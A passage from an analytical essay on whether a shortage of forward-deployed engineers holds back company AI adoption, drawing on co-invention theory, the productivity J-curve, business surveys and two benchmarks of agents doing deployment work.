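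The result is also hard to reconcile with the report's conclusion that the core barrier is "not infrastructure, regulation, or talent" but learning, meaning that most AI tools don't retain feedback or adapt to a company's work. An outside supplier brings people who have done the job before. If using one doubles the success rate, a lack of such people inside companies is one of the most natural explanations. Several of the complaints the report classes as learning problems also describe unfinished engineering. Users said that tools couldn't be customised to their workflows and broke on unusual cases, and an FDE spends much of the working week on these two problems.

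Elsewhere the same report calls organisational design the dominant barrier, while its respondents ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools first. NANDA also promotes a framework that helps AI agents work together, which the report lists among the technologies that will determine who succeeds. The report's diagnosis may still be right, since tools without memory were a real nuisance in early 2025, but it is weak evidence for ruling out a lack of skilled people.

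### Companies have to invent the use themselves

Economists had a theory for this sort of delay long before language models. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied large companies that were moving from mainframes to networks of smaller computers, which were cheaper and often better. Many of the companies with the most to gain moved late, because they had years of business rules built into their mainframe programs and had to work out new ways of doing the same jobs. Bresnahan and Greenstein called this work co-invention, because each customer has to invent its own use for the machine that the computer maker invented.

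Co-invention describes the insurer's situation well. Anthropic invented Claude, but only the insurer can decide that claims under £2,000 go to the agent, that a person makes every refusal, and that handlers now review proposals instead of filling in forms. The insurer would still have to make these decisions if it bought a better model, and it might have more of them to make. If the model could negotiate with a plumber, for example, the insurer would have to decide whether to let it.

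Factory owners had the same trouble with electricity. Many first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left the belts, shafts and machines where they were, which saved little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. MIT Sloan's account of research by Kristina McElheran, who studies how firms adopt AI, draws a comparable lesson from word processors and double-entry bookkeeping. She thinks the biggest barriers may be inertia and adjustment costs, and that "things start to come unglued" if a firm innovates in one part of a system and neglects the rest.

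Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how this kind of work can make a useful technology look like a waste of money at first. Statisticians measure productivity as output divided by inputs. While a company redesigns its work, it pays people to produce something valuable, such as new procedures and trained staff, that doesn't count as output:

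measured productivity = Y / L

true productivity = (Y + U) / L

Y is what the company sells or completes, L is the labour it uses, and U is the value of the new know-how it builds for itself.

Suppose six handlers at the insurer settle 600 claims a week, or 100 each. During the project the insurer brings in two more people, because the senior handlers are busy writing down rules and marking test cases. Eight people now settle the same 600 claims, so measured productivity drops to 75 each. True productivity is still 100 if the know-how they build is worth the labour that went into it, which is enough to settle 200 claims a week. Once the agent is live, checking a proposal takes 15 minutes, while settling a claim used to take 20, so four and a half people can do the work. Measured productivity rises to 133, which slightly overstates the gain because it leaves out the know-how the insurer is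 now using up. On a graph, the dip and the rise that follows look like a J.

The J-curve would explain how the use of agents at large companies could rise so much in a year without more of them reporting a profit, since they may be in the dip. But a company with a bad AI project also spends money and gets nothing back, so the two cases look identical until returns rise or fail to. The theory also doesn't cover the 63% of AI users in North Carolina who changed nothing, because they are not building any know-how that could benefit them later.

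Some evidence links redesigning work to better results. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the 92 high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the 1,429 other organisations. This means about 16% of the organisations that redesigned their work were high performers, against about 2% of those that hadn't, so most that redesigned still didn't get the profits that high performers did. The same person reported both the redesign and the result, and an executive who believes in AI may exaggerate both. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which has a much larger sample, also found that firms that had integrated AI more broadly tended to be doing better commercially. But successful firms have more money to spend on AI, so their success probably explains some of this link.

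In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI a transformative technology, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the capabilities of the models do. They contrast this with the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. The essay announces a new research organisation that will study the bottlenecks, so its central claim is partly a hypothesis that they intend to test.

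Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right, Anthropic could also be right about skills. Whoever does the co-inventing needs to know both what a model can do and how the claims department works, and few people do. A shortage of such people would slow organisational change, and to an outsider the company would seem unable to change. Kapoor and colleagues' argument counts mainly against the hope that the next model will solve the problem by itself. It leaves open whether companies lack engineers who can lead the change or managers who will allow it.

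### Does the demand for FDEs prove that talent is the barrier?

Job adverts for FDEs have multiplied, experienced FDEs are expensive, and perhaps one FDE job in eight is vacant. But companies may want FDEs so badly because they have so many other problems, so this doesn't show that a lack of FDEs is what keeps AI out of production.

The shortage of FDEs is real, but it results partly from other barriers to using AI. The insurer needs an FDE largely because its policy system is old, its records don't match and its security team has 200 questions. If all companies had tidy data and modern systems, far fewer would need anyone to spend months connecting a model to them. If Orosz is right that integration and meetings fill most of an FDE's time, much of the demand comes from these other barriers.

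A shortage of skilled people can still hold a company back, even if it is a symptom of another problem. If an insurer has data access and a willing claims director but nobody to build the agent, all it lacks is one forward-deployed engineer (FDE). But a second FDE would have little to do at an insurer whose directors won't agree on an acceptable error rate.

A shortage of engineers can therefore be severe and still explain only a small part of the delay. Imagine 100 stalled projects, of which 30 need only an engineer and 70 are waiting for something else, such as a decision or access to data. If 30 employers compete for 20 engineers, pay rises and a third of the jobs stay empty. Economists would call that a serious shortage, yet ten more engineers would still leave 70 of the 80 remaining projects stalled.

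How many real projects resemble the 30 and how many the 70? The evidence is indirect and points in both directions.

Businesses' forecasts suggest that a lack of skilled people stops few of them from using AI in simple ways. A company that wanted to use AI but couldn't find anyone to set it up would fall short of its plans. Businesses did fall short in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper summarised by TechInformed. By the first half of 2025, use was in line with plans, according to the Federal Reserve's (2026) comparison of adoption surveys. The latest Census figure is 2.3 percentage points above what businesses had predicted six months before. But the survey question also covers uses like the plumber's quotation, which don't need an FDE, and companies that know they can't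 hire may already have lowered their plans.

Differences in AI use between industries also count against a simple shortage of engineers as the explanation. In last winter's national Census figures, 38% of businesses in the information sector, which includes software companies, used AI. So did 34% in professional services and 31% in education, though few law firms or schools employ software engineers. The share was 12% in manufacturing, which employs many engineers of other kinds. Basic use seems to depend more on whether the work consists of reading and writing than on whether the business has programmers.

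Large companies should have an advantage if talent is the main problem, because they have more engineers and can pay more, but the evidence seems contradictory. Challapally and colleagues found that enterprises ran the most pilots and assigned the most staff, but had the lowest success rate in scaling them up. The best mid-sized companies took about 90 days to go from pilot to full implementation. In McKinsey's survey, however, 40% of large organisations were scaling agents, compared with 22% of smaller ones.

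Large companies can turn a smaller share of their pilots into working agents and still be more likely to have an agent at work, because they run more pilots. A large company that runs five pilots, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. A smaller company that runs one pilot with a 22% chance has more than twice the success rate per pilot, but is less likely to end up with a working agent. If large companies do convert a smaller share of their pilots despite having more engineers, the most obvious explanation is the number of people who have to approve each one.

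Some suppliers send engineers to their customers, so those customers have the skilled people. Even so, some customers of Ode, one such supplier, barely use what they get. Ode has plenty of skill but few people to spare, and it prefers companies whose chief executive makes AI a priority. It has apparently learned that sending engineers isn't worthwhile without that commitment.

The best evidence that a lack of skill does hold companies back comes from BBVA, where one visiting engineer greatly improved a credit tool that the bank's own team had struggled with. The bank had a budget, data and a department that wanted the tool, but lacked know-how. The NANDA study's result for bought systems also fits this explanation, though the study has faults. Some companies also pay a few million dollars for one project. They would be unlikely to spend that on engineers if their real problem was an indecisive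 director, although some companies do hire outsiders to avoid confronting the director.

McKinsey's survey also suggests that companies are not helpless without outside experts. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because its own people could build it with coding agents. Co-author Lieven Van der Veken says leaders used to assume that AI was beyond their own technology teams and now ask what they need to build the tools themselves. The ability to write code seems to be getting less scarce, so knowledge of the business, access and authority make up more of what companies need from an FDE.

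On this evidence, a lack of FDEs is a poor explanation for why three-quarters of American businesses don't use AI, because most of them see no use for it. It better explains delays at companies that have a worthwhile project, usable data and a manager who wants the result, but can't find anyone to lead the work. Nobody knows how common such companies are. They are probably a minority even of those with stalled pilots, but the shortage looks so severe in the job market because they are the ones competing to hire FDEs.

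### What would settle the question?

The easiest improvement would be to add a question to the Census Bureau's survey, which already reaches 1.2 million businesses over a 12-week cycle. It could ask businesses that started an AI pilot in the past year whether the pilot went live and, if not, what was holding it up. The answer options would need to be concrete, because "we had nobody who could build it" and "we had someone, but she couldn't get access to the data" are much easier to tell apart than "lack of skills" and "organisational barriers".

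Project records would be better still, because people forget and managers rarely blame themselves. Suppose the insurer's project takes 240 working days, and its log shows 70 days of engineering, 20 days waiting for an engineer to become free and 150 days waiting for approvals, data and decisions. A second engineer might save 40 or 50 days, while a director who answered email within a week might save 100. Consultancies and deployment companies must have hundreds of such logs. They have little incentive to publish them, since the logs would also show how much of the engineers' waiting time customers paid for.

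Researchers could also compare companies that hired an FDE with companies that made a similar offer but lost the candidate to a rival at the last moment. The two groups probably have similar data, managers and ambitions, so the difference in how many projects each had in production a year later would show what the engineer added. Comparing all companies that have FDEs with all those that don't would exaggerate the engineer's effect, because companies that hire one tend to be more serious about AI in the first place.

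Anthropic could run the cleanest test. If more qualified engineers apply to the Academy than it can take, it could choose among them by lot. Every nominee arrives with a named project, so Anthropic could check a year later how many projects in each group were in production. If 60% of the admitted engineers' projects were in production, compared with 40% of the others', training would clearly matter, but other factors would have to explain the 40% of admitted engineers' projects that were not. The groups would have to be fairly large. Even with 500 engineers in each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five or six percentage points, so the test could detect a benefit of ten points but might miss one of five.

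## Will the need for these engineers last?

Engineers who earn the Academy's badge in 2027 will get lasting value from their training only if companies still need people to fit AI systems to their own data and rules.

Andrew Ng thinks most of the engineers who put AI into production will be ordinary employees of the companies that use it. In *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, a letter he also posted on X around the start of June 2026, he describes forward deployed engineers (FDEs) as valuable and cites the job as evidence against predictions that employment will collapse. But he expects far more jobs for AI engineers, who build applications from language models and evals with the help of coding agents. He argues that a company might accept a few FDEs from a supplier but will want many more of its own staff on its projects. His own organisations hire both, but far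 more AI engineers. He also reports that clients struggle to find vendor-neutral FDEs. Nobody can predict which AI service will be best in a year, so a company that lets an FDE tie its processes to one vendor gives up a valuable freedom to switch.

Ng's argument is about who employs the engineers. The home insurer's own engineer would do much the same work on the water-damage agent as a visiting FDE. Ng's forecast is therefore worse for deployment companies than for the Academy, which trains customers' staff. His worry about vendors applies to both. Ng also has an interest, since his company DeepLearning.AI teaches AI engineering.

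Mahesh Kumar, chief marketing officer of the data management software company Acceldata, expects companies to need fewer FDEs as AI products mature. In TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, an opinion article from August 2026, he argues that companies need FDEs because AI models can respond differently each time, while business processes depend on predictable results. He says repeatable work moves into the product as an industry matures, so the heavy demand for FDEs is a sign that AI products are unfinished. A good project, in his view, leaves behind connectors and tests that make the next one less dependent on any particular engineer. Acceldata would benefit if companies spent more on finished software and less on engineers' time, but his prediction is reasonable and has a precedent.

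### What happened with cloud software

In the 2010s, large companies moved from software on their own servers to online subscriptions from firms such as Salesforce and Workday. They hired small consultancies to help because they were afraid of breaking old systems. *The more capable the agent, the more Forward Deployed Engineers you hire* lists what bigger firms then paid for these consultancies. Cloud Sherpas, with about 1,100 employees, sold for an estimated $350 million to $450 million, and Meteorix, with about 180, for $80 million to $100 million. That is roughly $320,000 to $560,000 per employee.

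Online software later became much easier to adopt. Sellers built the lessons from early customers into their products, and young companies used online software from the start, so they had nothing to move. Much of the specialist consultants' work passed to solutions architects, product managers and other staff at the software companies. Some customers still needed a consultant, but fewer did. This took years, though, and it happened as the software began to change less, which AI models show no sign of doing yet.

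Suppliers are already standardising what they can. In *Welcome to Google Cloud Next '26*, Kurian (2026) announced a platform that companies can use to build, run and govern agents. Google Cloud features other firms' ready-made agents in a marketplace after a four-step evaluation, which covers accuracy and the ability to finish a task alone. More than 70 agent platforms have adopted the skills format Anthropic published in December 2025, so a skill written for one platform can often work on another.

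The insurer might soon be able to buy an agent that reads plumbers' invoices, but a marketplace evaluation can't show whether the agent follows this insurer's exclusions or works with its policy system from the 1990s. Standard products will probably work first at small or recently founded companies, many of which use the same few programs. Those companies rarely hired FDEs, so the effect on FDE jobs could be small for some time.

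### What agents can already do

AI agents write most of the code at the leading AI developers, and several companies now sell agents for deployment work. Palantir's *AI FDE* describes an agent that transforms data and manages code from plain-language requests. Palantir (2025) released a trial version to customers that November. By March, the agent could also run evals and use the results to improve its work, with a developer overseeing it, according to 10x Partners' *Palantir DevCon 5* (2026). Two former heads of Palantir's forward deployed AI engineering have raised $30 million for Edra, a start-up that uses AI to analyse an organisation's records, according to Axios' *Former Palantir execs raise $30M for new startup* (2026). Google also says AI can automate some of a forward deployed engineer's work, according to The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed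 Engineers*, published in August.

These descriptions come mostly from sellers. Two research teams have tested how much of the job agents can do. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns 20 real projects into 95 tasks with simulated staff and a copy of each customer's system. In one task, a vice president at a drilling company wants a daily summary email and a chat box. The real problem is an old script that attributes the wrong hours of downtime to a contractor. The contractor disputes the claim every month, which suspends the company's credit for that month. The vice president has ruled the script out of scope. To succeed, the agent has to find the rule in the contract, confirm it with a cost engineer and get approval from someone who is away that week.

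A score of 0 means that the customer's business results didn't improve, and 1 means that they improved as much as with an expert's solution. The researchers subtracted a penalty for contacting staff, whose patience is limited:

score = improvement − cost of contact

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.56 after a penalty of 0.14. It solved only 14 of the 95 tasks, where solving a task meant scoring at least 0.8 without causing an incident such as an unauthorised action. Before the penalty, its systems reached 0.8 on 40 tasks. Nobody had told the agents that asking questions would lower their scores, so a single line of instructions might have considerably raised the number of tasks solved.

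On 20 of the tasks, the three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when the instructions stated all the rules, but between 0.39 and 0.62 when they had to discover the rules themselves. A vague or mistaken request lowered the average score by only another 0.04, which surprised the researchers, who had expected agents to build the wrong thing. Some of what people call judgment, such as noticing that a customer has asked for the wrong system, may therefore be easier to automate than discovering a rule that nobody wrote down.

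*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a task based on a real project at Oracle, where the researchers work. A forward-deployed engineer had spent four months on the project, building a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The researchers simulated the customer and had the models find out what the customer wanted. The best model found just over 80% of the hidden requirements, but the average was 60%. About a fifth of the facts the customer disclosed never reached the final document, and one agent that found 82% of the requirements left out the limit on response time.

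Agents then had to build the system. Two of eight attempts met all three targets, for accuracy on a standard test, valid queries and speed, but neither was as accurate as the human's system. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. The attempt that was most accurate on the standard tests produced invalid queries for 13 of 100 questions from the real customer, above the limit of ten. Other attempts ran into missing passwords and failed database connections, which a human would often fix by asking a colleague. The agents also had only 12 hours of computing time for training, so the comparison with a four-month project isn't entirely fair.

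| Step | What current agents can do | What they leave to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | often see past a mistaken request | getting the sponsor to agree |
| Finding the rules | get 72% to 85% of the key facts from staff | the missing facts, and rules that nobody has decided |
| Preparing the data | transform and join records | permission to use them |
| Building connectors and moving old systems | write most of the code | passwords, and old systems that behave oddly |
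| Testing | run evals and fix what fails | the acceptable error rate |
| Setting guardrails | build the limits | accepting the remaining risk |
| Security review | draft the answers | taking responsibility for them |
| Handover | write the instructions | persuading staff to use the system |

Neither study tested the last two steps, so those rows are an inference from how well models write.

AI attempts are cheap enough that even a modest success rate is attractive. Yang and colleagues capped each run at $8 of model use, which an FDE on $188,000 a year earns in about five minutes. But cheap attempts can do harm. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored below zero on 79 of the 95 tasks, so in most cases the customer would have been better off with no project. Someone has to be able to tell a good system from a harmful one before it goes live.

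Automation can only speed up the part of the job that it covers. techscoop reports a survey by Perspective AI in which 1,500 FDEs and people in similar jobs spent a median of 47% of their time on customer-facing work. If AI cut the time spent on everything else by four-fifths, a project would take 58% as long as before, and an engineer could finish 1.7 times as many projects. Even if AI did that work instantly, an engineer could finish at most 2.1 times as many. The survey included solutions engineers, who probably spend more time with customers than FDEs do. If customer-facing work took only a quarter of the time, as Orosz guessed for Google's FDEs, the limit would be four times as many.

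### Why the work may keep coming back

Experience at one company transfers imperfectly to the next. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing key facts within each scenario, such as which rule was out of date or who knew the answer. A leading model's best and worst scores on versions of the same scenario typically differed by 0.34 to 0.44, a large gap on a scale where 1 is an expert's solution. Gartner's *From AI Tools to Agentic Systems* attributes agents' failures more often to poor data context, inconsistent definitions and fragile integrations than to the quality of the model. A better model helps less with those problems, or when a director withholds approval.

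Meurer, whose team at Sierra has more than 120 engineers, gives another reason in Latent Space's *Forward Deployed Engineers and the future of software engineering*. A company wants every customer to get the same treatment, so even a model that could work out how to handle each product return shouldn't do so for the 100,000th time that week, and someone has to set down the process. Sierra has put agents into production at large organisations in as little as 40 to 60 days, and some abilities, such as answering questions from a knowledge base, carry over from one customer to another. But Meurer says each agent still needs fitting to the customer's systems, procedures and tone. She expects FDEs and product engineers to become more alike as code gets cheaper to write, with both groups talking to customers and building the product.

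Companies may also revisit decisions that seemed final when new models come out. On one day in July, Palantir (2026) added two new Google models to its platform. Suppose the insurer reruns its eval on a new model and the number of wrong payments falls from six in 500 to two. The directors could raise the £2,000 limit, let the agent refuse some claims, or have handlers check only a sample. The test takes a day, but getting the compliance officer, the claims director and the handlers to agree could take weeks. New models can also remove work. A strong enough one might make BBVA's extra reviewing agents, and the knowledge of how to arrange them, unnecessary.

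If each deployment costs less, companies may want more of them. The pump maker could pay a small firm $96,000 for an agent that saves $120,000 a year. If AI halved the firm's price, an agent that saved only $60,000 a year would pay for itself just as quickly, and most companies have more small chores than large ones. If engineers work 1.7 times as fast, deployments have to grow by more than 70% before the total hours of work increase. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations that were scaling agents grew by about half in a year. That growth alone wouldn't be enough, but many of these organisations probably also deployed more agents.

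Palantir has the longest record, having relied on FDEs for about two decades. In *FDE 101*, Bai calls forward deployment a design partnership that "never ends". But he also puts Palantir's average contract at around $4 million a year, against $1.2 million for ServiceNow, the next on his list of public software companies. A vendor can keep engineers on site indefinitely for a customer that pays $4 million, but not for one that pays $50,000. Palantir's software also took over many of the FDEs' early duties, and they moved on to harder ones. Its experience is good evidence that the role can last at large customers, but we can't infer much from it about mid-sized ones.

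The work may outlast the job title. *Forward Deployed Engineering Is About To Get Diluted* predicts, much as Orosz does, that FDEs will become a new kind of systems integrator, because suppliers such as Microsoft rely partly on firms such as Accenture and Capgemini for this work. Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, accepts that standard products may eventually replace embedded teams, but advises buyers not to pay today as though that had already happened. That advice seems right because the agents in both studies still need a capable person working with them, although the tests date from this autumn and models improve quickly.

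### What will a badge from 2027 be worth?

If agents do nearly all of the coding and integration by 2028, but people still have to uncover unwritten rules, agree on error rates and win over the staff, a badge holder would keep the more valuable part of what she learned. According to IT之家, Shambhavi stressed communication above the other qualities of a good candidate because redesigning a whole workflow depends on people who can work with others. The 12-week project gives residents practice at this. The badge holder's knowledge of how one version of Claude behaves would be out of date. Corfield seems to expect this, since he told Millward that the residency "isn't one and done" and has to be iterative because the technology is.

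She could still lose much of her pay premium, because more people could do the job. In *Why the best engineer might not be a forward deployed engineer*, a blog post for the software firm Hotovo, Krajčíriková (2026) observes that product owners, who decide what a team should build, are getting more involved with the code, while engineers are getting more involved with the client. If only one person in five codes well, and coding ability is unrelated to the other skills an FDE needs, dropping the coding requirement makes five times as many people eligible. An experienced claims manager with a coding agent might then compete with the insurer's engineer. Engineers who can only code would be in more trouble than she would.

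Her value would also depend on her employer and on when she earns the badge. If she can finish 1.7 times as many projects, a consultancy can send her to more clients, but the insurer may run out of processes worth automating. Someone who earns the badge in January 2027 can use it for most of a year before the last of the 10,000 arrive. By that December, a new holder will face far more competition and better agents.

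However, the training doesn't have to stay useful for long to be worth its cost. Teaching a resident costs Anthropic about $10,000, and her employer pays about $2,800 for a week of her salary. If the course raised her yearly output by the whole $43,000 gap between the advertised pay of FDEs and ordinary engineers, it would pay for itself in under four months. With a quarter of that gain, it would take about 14 months. If the need lasted two more years, that would probably justify taking the course, but not building a whole career on the title.

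### Signs to watch

| Measure | If the need is fading | If the need is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer-hours per deployment, for projects of similar difficulty | keep falling towards zero | fall, then level off |
| Engineer-hours in the year after launch | close to none | rise again with each new model |
| Total engineer-hours across all deployments | fall | hold steady or rise |
| Pay premium and number of FDEs | both fall | at least one holds up |
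| Agents' scores when they have to discover the rules | approach their scores with the rules stated | stay well below |

Hours per deployment can be misleading without the total hours across all deployments. If hours per deployment fall by 60% while the number of deployments triples, engineers have 20% more work. Comparisons over time also need to use similar projects, because companies may do the easy ones first and leave harder ones, such as the 1990s policy systems, until later.

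A fall in the pay premium would also be ambiguous. If it falls while the number of FDEs grows, that is probably because more people have learned the job, which is the Academy's purpose. If both fall, companies want fewer FDEs. Job adverts are a poor substitute for the number of FDEs, since employers may drop the title and keep the work. Kumar suggests that customers look at time to production, sustained use and how well they manage without the supplier. The insurer could check how well it manages alone by seeing whether its own staff can move the agent to a new model without outside help.

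Suppliers are unlikely to publish their engineers' hours, so a public test may come sooner. Yang and colleagues are collecting scores from human experts who start with only the sponsor's request, as the agents did. The best agent is already close to the experts if they average 0.6, but far behind if they average 0.9.
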